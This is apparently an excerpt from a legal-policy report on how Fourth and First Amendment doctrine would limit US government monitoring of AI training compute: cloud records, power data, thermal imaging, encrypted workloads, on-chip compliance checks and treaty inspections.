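Lower courts also seem unlikely to extend the exception this far. The Congressional Research Service found that at least some federal courts had been reluctant to apply *Carpenter* to other kinds of digital records, though those rulings predate *Chatrie*. A hobbyist who rents a few chips for a personal project would have a somewhat better argument than a company, but a rule aimed at large training runs would not affect hobbyists.

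Stored files are different because a developer's training data, code and model weights closely resemble the documents that Kagan mentioned. Gorsuch's approach may protect them even better, because it depends on property rather than on how personal the information is. Cloud contracts usually provide that customers own what they store, and a developer can copy, change or delete its weights whenever it likes. Six Supreme Court justices would therefore probably vote to require a warrant to take a model from a cloud company's servers.

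The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 already makes a similar distinction. The government can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, means of payment and times of use from a company that provides computing services to the public, but in practice it needs a warrant for the contents of stored files. The Act also limits what such a company may give the government voluntarily, so any rule requiring routine reports about customers, as the 2024 cloud proposal would have, would have to be consistent with it.

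Performance logs are harder to classify. Cloud companies record how busy each chip is, how much memory it uses and how much data passes between chips, partly to find faults. They create these logs for their own purposes, which favors the government. But wireless carriers also created the records in *Carpenter* for their own purposes, and the Court still protected those records because they revealed so much. A developer could reasonably argue that second-by-second logs reveal how it designed its model, but the same argument would be weak for monthly averages.

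The government might try to avoid the problem by asking a cloud company a question instead of demanding the records, such as whether any customer had trained a model on sequences from dangerous viruses. On Alito's reasoning, this would be a request for a fact, not for anyone's files. But Gorsuch thought the government searched Chatrie's data as soon as it made Google look through it, and the majority also found a search even though Google handed over only a summary. The question is probably lawful without a warrant if the cloud company can answer from its invoices, but if it has to open customers' files, the government has probably ordered a search of all of them.

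The question the Court sent back would then matter. A warrant to search every customer's files for one illegal model would, like the warrant in *Chatrie*, start from an activity and work back to a person, but it would be far more intrusive.

### Subpoenas and compulsory reports

The third-party doctrine concerns the customer's rights, but a cloud company also has rights in its own records, as the hotels in *Patel* did in their guest registers. These rights are fairly weak. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand special reports from salt producers on whether they were obeying an earlier order. The Court held that an agency may demand information merely to check that companies are complying with the law, provided the agency has the authority to ask, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant.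 The Court added that corporations cannot expect as much privacy as individuals.

If a statute authorized the inquiry, a Commerce Department subpoena would easily pass this test if it asked for the names of all customers who rented more than 10,000 chips at once last year. A demand for every record about every customer might not pass. The company would also have the precompliance review that *Patel* requires.

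The government can also subpoena the AI developer itself. The developer could then have to produce internal documents that the government would need a warrant to get from the developer's cloud provider. This difference makes some sense because a developer that receives a subpoena knows about it and can object, while Miller and Chatrie learned nothing until the government already had their records. However, a corporation cannot refuse on the ground that the documents would incriminate it.

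A reporting rule goes further than a subpoena because it requires everyone it covers to hand over information repeatedly, without any particular investigation. The leading case is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued. The Court rejected the banks' challenge to the rule because the reports were limited in content and related to a legitimate purpose, and because the banks were parties to the transactions. It declined to decide the depositors' claim because none had alleged a cash transaction that large.

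Justices Powell and Blackmun cast two of the six votes for the government, but they warned in an opinion by Powell that a much lower reporting threshold would raise serious constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a great deal about a person's beliefs and activities. Their warning matters for AI because a fixed computing threshold covers more companies each year as chips improve and get cheaper. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations closely resembles the rule in *Shultz* while it applies to a handful of large companies, but it would be harder to defend if it came to cover university laboratories.

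A federal judge in New York found such a limit in January 2019. New York City had passed an ordinance requiring Airbnb and a competitor to report every month on all their listings in the city, including hosts' names, addresses and earnings, whether or not the city suspected anyone of renting illegally. The judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights. The city later settled for a narrower rule. The decision does not bind other courts, but a cloud company ordered to report on all its customers would certainly cite it.

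### Recent challenges to bulk financial reporting

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 tested how far *Shultz* extends. It required about 32 million mostly small companies to give the Treasury the names, birth dates, addresses and identity documents of the people who owned or controlled them. Most challengers argued that Congress lacked the power to pass the Act, but some also relied on the Fourth Amendment. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan ruled that the reports amounted to an unreasonable search. That December, a federal appeals court in Atlanta disagreed in a different case and upheld the Act, though it left room for individual companies to object to how the Act applied to them.

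By then the dispute had little practical effect on American companies, because the Treasury had exempted them in March 2025. The Michigan ruling would be hard to apply to a narrow AI rule, because a small landlord has to report her passport details merely for forming a company, while a training-run rule applies only to developers who do what the government wants to regulate.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demand for records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a closer comparison to know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. In 2016 the IRS used a "John Doe" summons, which seeks records about taxpayers the agency cannot yet name, to request information on every American customer who had traded between 2013 and 2015. A court must approve such a summons in advance. When Coinbase refused to comply, the IRS narrowed its demand to customers with at least $20,000 of one type of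 transaction in a year, which left 14,355 accounts. In 2017 a judge narrowed it again, excluding customers' correspondence but allowing names, birth dates, addresses and transaction records.

James Harper, a Coinbase customer who said he had paid all his taxes, sued to make the IRS return or destroy his records. He lost in the First Circuit in *James Harper v. Daniel I. Werfel* (2024). The judges thought his records were much like Miller's bank statements. Harper warned that once the IRS could connect him to his Bitcoin addresses, it could follow his transactions on Bitcoin's public ledger, including future ones. The court accepted that this was likely but held that it made no difference. Harper also argued that the records were his property, but the court found that Coinbase had created most of them and that he had identified no law that made them his.

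Harper asked the Supreme Court to overturn or limit the third-party doctrine. The Court refused to hear the case in June 2025, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented him. A year later, *Chatrie* weakened one of the First Circuit's arguments. The First Circuit had distinguished Harper's records from those in *Carpenter* partly because people choose to make each Coinbase transaction, and Kagan gave little weight to that kind of choice. But the comparison with bank records remains, and it would probably be enough for Harper to lose again.

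The Coinbase case also shows that court review can narrow a demand for records, even without requiring probable cause. The test for an IRS summons under *United States v. Powell* (1964) is easy to pass. The IRS needs only a legitimate purpose, relevant questions, a request for information it does not already have, and compliance with its own procedures. But because Coinbase could fight the summons in court, the IRS got records on far fewer customers than it first requested, and less information about each. The 2024 cloud proposal had no comparable court review for its routine reports.

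### Heat and aerial photographs

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 50,000 chips draw more than 60 megawatts before cooling, which is more than 50,000 American homes use. The operator has to remove that heat, usually with large equipment on the roof or beside the building.

The Supreme Court's main case about heat, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), concerned a home. In 1992, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under powerful lamps in Florence, Oregon. From a car on the street, they scanned his house for a few minutes with a thermal imager and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. They used the scan, along with tips and his power bills, to get a search warrant. The Court held, five to four, that the scan was itself a search because the agents had used a device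 not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in.

*Kyllo* would therefore protect someone who runs an AI server in a garage, but probably not a commercial data center. In *Kyllo*, the Court distinguished *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), an earlier decision about an industrial site. Dow had refused the Environmental Protection Agency a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan. The agency could have sought an administrative warrant, but instead it hired a commercial photographer, who photographed the plant with a precision mapping camera from as low as 1,200 feet.

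Dow had worked hard to hide the plant from competitors, and it argued that the photographs exposed trade secrets. The Court ruled against it, again by five to four. It reasoned that the open areas of an industrial plant were more like a field than the yard of a house, and it noted that the agency had used a conventional camera that anyone could buy. If an AI company refused to let a regulator in, the regulator could do the same thing to count the cooling units and generators, look for new power lines and estimate how many chips the site can support.

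One of the two limits the Court suggested in *Dow* was that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that the public could not generally get, "such as satellite technology". That limit has lost most of its force because anyone can now buy detailed satellite images. Epoch AI, a research group, already uses them to estimate the size of the largest AI data centers. Thermal images from satellites are also on sale, which would make it hard for an operator to argue that only the government has the technology.

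The second limit, which is more useful to operators, is the Court's warning that a device able to penetrate walls and record discussions of chemical formulas or other trade secrets would raise much more serious questions. A single thermal image shows roughly how much power a site is using. Continuous thermal monitoring could also show when a company starts and finishes a big training run, which competitors would like to know. An operator could argue that continuous monitoring reveals what goes on inside the building, but it would still have to persuade a court to extend the protection *Kyllo* gave a home to a commercial site.

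### Electricity records

Electricity records can reveal the same thing more precisely. When a model trains, thousands of chips often work and pause together, so the power draw may rise and fall in a pattern. Readings taken every second might show that pattern, but a monthly bill would not.

The leading case on detailed readings comes from Naperville, Illinois, where the city owns the electric utility. The city replaced residents' old meters, which produced one reading a month, with smart meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. A residents' group sued, and in 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search, because appliances have recognizable patterns of use and the data could show when people were home and what they were doing. The court found that the third-party doctrine did not apply, because the utility was part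 of the government rather than a third party and residents had no real choice about having electricity at home.

The city still won. Relying on *Camara*'s distinction between housing inspections and criminal searches, the court found the search reasonable because the utility wanted the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. But the court warned that the result might change if the city took readings more often or made the data easily available to the police.

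Police in Sacramento, California, already had that kind of access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented the residents who sued, says the program ran for more than a decade. Several times a year, police asked the publicly owned utility to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy users and for hourly patterns that might indicate marijuana growing. The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips.

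Many of the tips were wrong. Alfonso Nguyen, a plaintiff, recounts in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* that sheriff's deputies twice came to the house he shares with his elderly mother, and that one accused him of growing marijuana, which he had never done, and threatened to arrest him. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote that police who follow up on such data often find fish tanks, medical devices or people mining cryptocurrency. Mining cryptocurrency uses power in much the same way as running AI chips at home. One eight-chip server running constantly would use about 7,300 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly eight times as much as an average American household.

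The residents won in part, under a state privacy statute. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop giving police customer data for whole zip codes without an ongoing investigation. The utility had given police a request form with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The court found that regular requests for everyone's data, in the hope of finding a crime, did not count as an ongoing investigation. It rejected the claim that the program violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, and all the claims against the city and its police chief.

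EFF disputes the constitutional ruling, arguing that the utility was searching detailed data at the request of the police. What the Seventh Circuit said in Naperville makes that argument persuasive for the hourly data. The residents' lawyers later asked for about $2.1 million in fees and costs, according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney Fees* (2026). At that cost, few of the people the police wrongly suspected could have afforded to bring such a case themselves.

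A regulator looking for unregistered data centers would have a much easier time in court. Private companies serve most American electricity customers, so the third-party doctrine would usually apply to ordinary billing records. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that a Nebraska man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his electricity billing records. State laws like California's may give customers more protection, but they could not block a valid federal subpoena. The government's position would be weaker if it ordered utilities to take more frequent readings than they needed, because the utilities might then be acting as government agents. A regulator could also ask only about customers who draw more than 20 megawatts, which would exclude every house in Sacramento but still find a cluster of 50,000 chips.

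## Legal scholarship on looking inside encrypted workloads

Invoices and power readings can show that a customer has trained a large model, but not what kind. To find out whether the model could help hackers, someone would have to look at the customer's code, data or finished model. The 2025 study by Lu, a graduate of Stanford Law School, appears to be the only full-length legal analysis of this kind of inspection.

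Lu concludes that the government can make cloud companies report how much computing their customers use. But making the companies decrypt customers' data may violate the customers' Fourth Amendment rights, and making them build decryption tools may violate the companies' right to free speech. Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, the June 2026 ruling on phone location records, which supports some of these arguments more than others.

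### What cloud companies can see

Amazon, Microsoft and Google encrypt customers' stored files, scrambling them so that only someone with a secret key can read them. The cloud company can unscramble the files when a court orders it to if it manages the key, but not if the customer keeps the only key.

Even then, chips ordinarily have to process unencrypted data, so a cloud operator might be able to read it during processing unless the customer also uses confidential computing. Lu reports that staff can maintain Amazon's version only through a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

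The companies' policies mostly match their technology. Amazon promises to disclose customer content only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft says it does not build back doors into its products or give governments its encryption keys. Google's looser terms let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

This creates a problem for rules like the 2024 cloud proposal, which did not specify how anyone would identify a model that could help with cyberattacks. No one can identify such a model from usage figures. The proposal applied only to training runs that the cloud company knew about, so a company that could not see its customers' work might have had little to report. A government that wanted more information would have to order companies to inspect that work.

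### When a company searches for the government

An order to inspect workloads could turn the cloud company into a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then limit its searches. Lu tests this idea against cases about images of child sexual abuse. Online platforms find these images mainly by hash matching, in which software reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images.

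Courts have accepted thin evidence that companies monitor users for their own reasons. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), an appeals court found Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose sufficient. Cloud companies could point to their usage policies, which already forbid some malicious uses, but Lu doubts this would excuse monitoring they began only because a law required it.

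The Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which Justice Gorsuch cited in *Chatrie*, strengthens the customer's argument. Federal rules required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed but did not require other tests. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them. It would be easier to argue that the amendment applies if a law ordered cloud companies to inspect training data.

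But the Court upheld the railroads' tests, finding them reasonable without warrants or individual suspicion because they served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. A cloud company's inspections are therefore not illegal just because the company is classified as a government agent. A rule meant to prevent accidents with dangerous models could draw on *Skinner* more easily than one meant to catch foreign hackers, which would look much more like police work.

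When a company has searched something for its own reasons, officials may repeat the search without a warrant, but the company's search does not entitle them to see more. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that the clearinghouse counted as part of the government and had seen more than AOL had.

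In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled against the government because an agent had opened files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. The court in *Miller*, the 2020 Google case, had ruled for the government, reasoning that Google's matching was reliable enough that the detective learned nothing new by opening the files.

*Miller*'s reasoning would apply poorly to AI. A hash match shows that a file copies an image someone has already seen, but a warning about a training run is a guess about a model nobody has examined, so an official who opened the model would almost certainly learn something new. The cloud company could have an employee examine it first, but Lu warns that the more a company does to satisfy a monitoring law, the harder it becomes to claim a private motive.

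### Whether encryption creates a right to privacy

A customer who objects to such a search must show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Using encryption is good evidence that the customer actually expected privacy, but Lu found no settled answer on whether it also makes that expectation reasonable. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas compared encrypted files to closed containers, which officers usually need a warrant to open. Lee Tien, a lawyer at EFF, reads *Katz* as support for the idea that people can sometimes create a right to privacy by taking precautions, because the Supreme Court stressed in that case that the caller had shut the door of the telephone booth.

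Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in the Fourth Amendment, took the opposite view in a 2001 article whose argument he later called "highly counterintuitive". He argued that the Amendment limits how the government gets information, but not how it tries to understand what it already has. If the police lawfully obtain a letter in Spanish or in code, they may translate it. In one case he discusses, tax investigators had pieced together shredded documents from a man's trash, and a court held that the shredding gave him no right to privacy. Kerr considers encryption similar because it makes a message hard to understand but doesn't stop anyone from obtaining it.

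Sean Edgett's *Double Clicking on Fourth Amendment Protection* (2003) defends comparing encryption to a lock and argues that Kerr's main cases do not fit modern encryption. Other critics cited by Lu point out that anyone can learn Spanish, but nobody can realistically guess a modern encryption key. They add that some defendants in Kerr's cases lost for other reasons, such as because they had thrown the papers away. These replies weaken Kerr's examples more than his principle, because the difficulty of reading something does not explain why the government may not try to read it.

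The dispute matters less for cloud computing than it may seem, because Kerr's argument applies only after the government has lawfully obtained the encrypted data. It does not justify taking that data from a cloud company. If customers have Fourth Amendment rights in files on a company's servers, officials would ordinarily need a warrant to take even an encrypted copy. Kerr's view would matter more if officials got the data some other way, for instance if the cloud company volunteered it.

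In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that customers have such rights, which supports Lu's conclusion but makes part of the argument unnecessary. Lu had suggested that cloud customers who turn on encryption have a stronger claim than phone users because they deliberately hide their data, but Chatrie won on this point without having hidden anything from Google.

In a practice guide, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) reads *Chatrie* as covering other kinds of data. It advises lawyers to ask how sensitive the data are and whether the customer wanted the company to see them or only to process them. Defense lawyers have an interest in reading the case broadly, but the second question would favor a developer, because it pays a cloud company to run its training code, not to read it.

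The Court's holding covers only phone location records, though, and much of its reasoning concerned how people use phones in daily life. A corporation's training data is less personal. Lu replies that such data can include medical or financial records, but a developer could not simply claim the privacy of the people in those records as its own. The developer's best argument is probably that the code and model are its property and trade secrets.

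### Terms of service as consent

Officials don't need a warrant if someone validly consents to a search, so a cloud company might put consent in its terms of service. Courts disagree about whether this works. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal judge in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scan of his OneDrive folders by accepting terms that let the company open files to enforce its rules. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that a customer kept his rights in his email even though the provider had reserved access to it, just as tenants keep their rights in an apartment that the landlord may enter.

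A New York judge took a middle position in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), ruling that a company's terms establish consent if they clearly warn that the company will actively help the police, but not if they only mention law enforcement in passing. According to Lu, none of the three big cloud companies' terms contains such a warning.

*Chatrie* makes it harder to rely on fine print. Alito pointed out in dissent that Google told its users it might share location information with law enforcement. The majority still found a search, and noted that the prompts to turn on Location History did not explain that Google might share the data this way. The justices did not rule on consent, so a clearer warning might still count as consent.

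Congress could require cloud companies to add a prominent inspection clause to their terms of service. A large AI developer could hardly claim that it had not seen the clause. But it could argue that its consent was not voluntary, because federal law would force every American cloud company to demand the same clause. Kerr, whose survey of these cases Lu uses, thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent.

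### Why usage figures are different

Lu would give much less protection to figures on how much computing a customer used. The argument starts from *Smith*, the 1979 case about dialed telephone numbers. Lower courts have treated internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails the same way. Lu puts chip purchases and usage logs in this category, although *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* leave room to argue that very detailed logs deserve protection.

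The figures that are easiest to collect lawfully are also the least useful for assessing danger. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of usage and accepts that regulators would learn less.

### Reports as compelled speech

A cloud company also has a First Amendment right not to speak. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when the government tells someone what to say, but they are more lenient about factual statements in business. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under the *Zauderer* test, the government may require a disclosure that is purely factual, uncontroversial, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

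Lu expects a requirement to report a customer's name, payment details and computing use to survive a legal challenge easily. The government would have to show that the requirement was reasonably related to a substantial interest, and national security would qualify. Cloud companies could object that a hostile customer would avoid being reported by splitting a large training run into smaller jobs. Lu thinks a judge would probably let the government decide whether reporting would work.

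A duty to report whether a model is dangerous would be harder to defend. The cloud company would have to predict what the model could do and decide which uses count as malicious. Both are opinions on which experts may disagree. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to let California require a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because most scientific bodies had not found that it causes cancer.

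An even closer case came in August 2024, when the same court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court treated this as compelled speech even though the reports were confidential. But those businesses had to give opinions about the speech on their own sites, while a cloud company would be assessing what software can do. A court might therefore be more lenient with an AI rule, especially if the government specified a standard test and asked only for the score.

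### Orders to write decryption tools

If a cloud company cannot read its customers' data, the government might order it to build a way in. Lu considers this compelled speech, on the theory that programmers express ideas when they write code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor sued to publish encryption source code online, and an appeals court held that the First Amendment covers such code. Another appeals court reached a similar result in *Bernstein* in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion.

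In those disputes, the government had stopped people from sharing code with other programmers. An engineer who writes a decryption tool under a court order may have no audience. Several scholars argue that such code is purely functional, more like a machine part than an essay, and that the First Amendment does not cover it. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does even when the code is partly expressive. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

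A court nearly had to decide the question in the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some security features on a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, including one that could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Apple argued that the judge lacked the authority to issue the order, and that forcing it to write code it strongly opposed would be compelled speech. The government replied that the software would not communicate anything to the public. The judge never ruled on Apple's objections.

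A judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case that February, but because no statute authorized it. Congress could remove that objection by passing a law, but a law could not override the First Amendment, so Lu's argument would matter most against a new statute.

Lu tries to get around the functional-code argument by pointing to the companies' public promises. Amazon, Microsoft and Google advertise their inability to read customers' data, so a back door would force them to contradict their own position on privacy. The difficulty is that many ordinary product rules make companies build things that conflict with their advertising. Since 1994, federal law has also required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can wiretap them, and courts have not treated that as compelled speech. (The law generally does not make them decrypt calls when only the customer has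 the key.)

Lu's argument about the scale of the order is more convincing. Apple's case involved one phone belonging to a dead attacker, while a back door in a cloud service would weaken security for every customer to find a few. The government would probably lose under strict scrutiny, but a court might never apply it, so the customers' Fourth Amendment claim is the stronger objection to a back door.

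### A check that returns only one answer

Engineers have proposed avoiding the conflict with a check that tells the regulator only whether a training run complies with a rule. Unlike the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which was designed to give the government access to a spare key, this kind of check would leave officials unable to read the data. It might work like this:

1. The regulator publishes a small program that applies the rule, for example by adding up the operations in a training run and comparing the total with a legal limit. The developer can inspect the program before using it.
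2. The program runs inside the chips' protected area, next to the developer's code and data.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the checking program, which would change if anyone altered the program.
4. The program produces one answer, "compliant" or "not compliant". The chip signs the answer and the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the hardware, along with a fresh random number from the regulator, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
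5. The regulator checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, the answer came from a genuine chip running the published program.

Parts of this system already exist. Nvidia has sold AI chips with confidential computing since the H100, and customers already use signed reports to confirm that a chip is genuine and running approved software. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that runs safety tests on a language model inside protected hardware, which hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. The prototype tested a finished model but did not monitor a training run.

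Monitoring training is harder because each chip does only a small part of it. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so it would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26. The checking program would have to combine signed counts from thousands of chips and establish which ones were used to train the same model. It would also miss any chips that the developer had not registered. A check for dangerous abilities would be harder still, because experts would first have to agree on a test for them.

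Confidential computing mainly protects customers from a cloud company's staff and software, but a developer trying to cheat a regulator may own the building and have months to tamper with the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys used to sign reports from Intel processors. They also used those keys to fake the protections on Nvidia chips. A regulator would need physical seals, inspections or better hardware before it could trust such reports.

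In a July 2025 study of how countries might verify an AI agreement, Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary tools. Lu also treats these checks as something regulators could adopt later. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist even on-chip checks that collect no private information, because sharing anything with the government can make customers doubt the security of the whole system.

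### The comparison with a drug-sniffing dog

If such a check worked, the government would probably compare it to a drug-sniffing dog. In 1998 an Illinois state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper wrote a warning, a second officer walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the officers found marijuana. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that the sniff did not violate the Fourth Amendment. The treatise chapter *Use of Dogs and Other "Binary" Investigative Techniques to Discover Contraband* quotes Justice Stevens's reasoning that the sniff revealed only "a substance that no individual has any right to possess".

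Simmons (2005), in *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes*, calls this a binary search, one that reveals only whether something illegal is present. He expected the ruling to encourage other binary searches, such as handheld gun detectors and software that scans email for illegal images. In a later law review note, Denae Kassotis describes hash matching as a binary method that can scan billions of messages in seconds. A compliance check could scan every large training run in the country in much the same way.

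The comparison works only if the check never reveals anything lawful. The 2023 executive order allowed training runs above 10^26 operations but required developers to report them. A check that flagged every run of that size would reveal lawful business plans, so *Caballes* would not cover it. The program would have to flag only large runs that were missing from the government's register. A binary check would be easier to design for a law that banned training runs above a fixed size.

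The regulator would also have to keep the question fixed. If officials could change the limit freely, they could ask whether a run exceeded 10^24 operations, then 10^25, and so on until they had a good estimate of its size. With a new program, they could ask about something else. A regulator might change a checking program overnight with a software update, whereas a drug dog takes months to retrain. A developer would want the law to specify the program and require notice before any change.

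Where the check takes place may be an even bigger problem for the government. The dog in *Caballes* sniffed the air outside a car that was already lawfully stopped. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a dog onto a man's porch, and the Court held that this was a search because they had intruded on his property to gather evidence. A mandatory program that runs on a company's own chips and reads their memory looks more like *Jardines*. As with location checks, the government would have a better argument if the program came with the chips.

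*Caballes* also left open how accurate a binary search must be. Justice Souter, dissenting, cited a study in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 percent of the time in artificial tests. Even a much more accurate check could produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a program checks 10,000 training runs, ten of which are illegal. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will also flag about 100 legal runs. Only about one flag in eleven will be correct, which would be weak support for a warrant to open a developer's files.

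Simmons's second question is how long officers may delay people to conduct a binary search. The Supreme Court partly answered it in 2015, when it held that police may not prolong a completed traffic stop to wait for a dog. A check that ran in the background would not raise this problem, but one that paused thousands of chips might count as a seizure. At a few dollars per chip-hour, such a pause could also quickly become expensive.

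Scholars and judges also disagree about whether to assess a scan by the data it processes or the results it produces. Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that courts should look mainly at how officials set the filter and what the results expose to human observation, not at how much data the filter scans. On that view, a well-designed compliance check would be a very small search, or none. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* points the other way, because he counted Google's own look through the data as a search. The majority did not choose between these approaches, but it held that an action can be a search even if it reveals very little.

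A regulator would be unwise to rely on *Caballes* alone. It could also ask a judge for an administrative warrant that named the program, the limit and the sites, explaining in its request that officials would see only the final answer. Courts consider how intrusive a search is when they decide whether it is reasonable, so the check's narrow design would help the government even if a court rejected the comparison to a dog sniff.

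## Inspection under arms-control treaties and European law

An international agreement to limit AI would probably have to let foreign inspectors check data centers in the United States. The country already admits foreign inspectors to privately owned chemical plants under a treaty, and Congress has written a procedure for getting a warrant when an owner refuses them.

### Treaties and the Bill of Rights

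A treaty cannot authorize searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England in 1953. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try service members' families for crimes there, and one convicted her of murder. The Supreme Court upheld an order freeing her because the Constitution did not let the military try civilian family members for capital crimes in peacetime. Justice Black wrote that the government cannot use an agreement with another country to gain powers the Constitution denies it.

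Black wrote for only four justices, according to the U.S. Supreme Court syllabus, and two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds. But in 1988 a majority repeated his statement as settled law in a case about protests outside embassies. Spiro, in *Treaties, international law, and constitutional rights*, calls the doctrine "constitutional hegemony" and questions it, but American courts still follow it.

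A foreign inspector, such as one from The Hague, can enter an American company's building against its wishes only if federal officials force the company to admit them. A court would almost certainly treat that as a search by the US government, so the Fourth Amendment would apply even though it restrains only that government.

### Inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that member countries comply with it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts them in the United States and also runs the export controls on AI chips.

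In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a plant that has declared its work with certain chemicals. Under BIS's *Part 716*, a federal regulation, a plant is subject to these visits if it makes more than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals, or more than 200 metric tons of some common industrial ones. Any member country can request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of cheating, and under BIS's *Part 717*, inspectors can go to sites that have never had to declare anything.

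Before the United States joined, critics warned that these inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment. A witness from the Cato Institute told a congressional subcommittee that much depended on whether the exception for closely regulated industries would cover the inspections, and praised a law professor's arguments that it would not. The exception would have been especially hard to apply to challenge inspections, which can take place in any building in the country.

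The U.S. Senate (1997) avoided the problem by requiring warrants. The last of its 28 conditions for approving the treaty made the president certify that the government would get a warrant whenever an owner withheld consent. Routine inspections would need an administrative warrant, and challenge inspections would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. President Clinton gave Congress that certification, and Congress wrote the same warrant rules into law the next year.

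The details are in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. For a routine inspection, a judge must "promptly issue" the warrant if the government swears to the following:

- The Convention is in force for the United States, and the site has to report under it and is subject to routine inspection.
- The visit has a purpose that the Convention allows, such as checking that the plant's declarations are accurate.
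- The OPCW chose the site by the Convention's procedures. For plants that handle the more common chemicals, it must pick at random, weighting the choice by geography and by what it knows about each site.
- The visit respects the annual limits. Most kinds of plant can't have had more than one routine inspection already that year, and plants handling the more common chemicals share a national limit of 20.
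- The government has listed the areas, documents and items that inspectors will search, and the earliest and latest dates of the visit.

The government does not have to suspect the plant of anything. The list is essentially the neutral plan that the Supreme Court asked for in *Barlow's*, the 1978 workplace-safety case, and it leaves the judge little to decide.

For a challenge inspection, the government needs evidence showing probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the 1998 law. It must also give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons. This could be a problem if that country learned of the violation from a spy, because it might not want to tell an American judge how it knows. The Convention requires a country facing a challenge inspection to give the greatest access it can, but lets it take into account any constitutional obligations it has on searches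 and seizures. If it withholds any access, it must try to resolve the suspicion in other ways.

Congress also limited what inspectors may learn. They may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the Convention requires it, and nobody may send a sample to a foreign laboratory. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace-safety agency may not. Excluding them stops regulators from using a treaty inspection to look for pollution or safety violations, though an FBI agent who sees evidence of a crime is unlikely to ignore it.

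Section 102 of the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right for the Convention's purposes in return for a federal contract or benefit. A similar rule would be particularly useful in an AI law, because a chip company might otherwise admit inspectors mainly for fear of losing an export license. Congress would have to specify that a license counts as a benefit.

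### What happens when an owner refuses

A routine inspection of an unwilling chemical company would go roughly like this:

1. The OPCW tells the US government which plant it wants to see. The government must notify the owner in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. Under the U.S. Code, the notice gives the basis for choosing the plant, the dates and the inspectors' names.
2. The owner has four hours to consent, and may refuse "for any reason or no reason". A company that has already negotiated an agreement on how inspections will work can still refuse.
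3. BIS seeks an administrative warrant. The judge normally hears only from the government.
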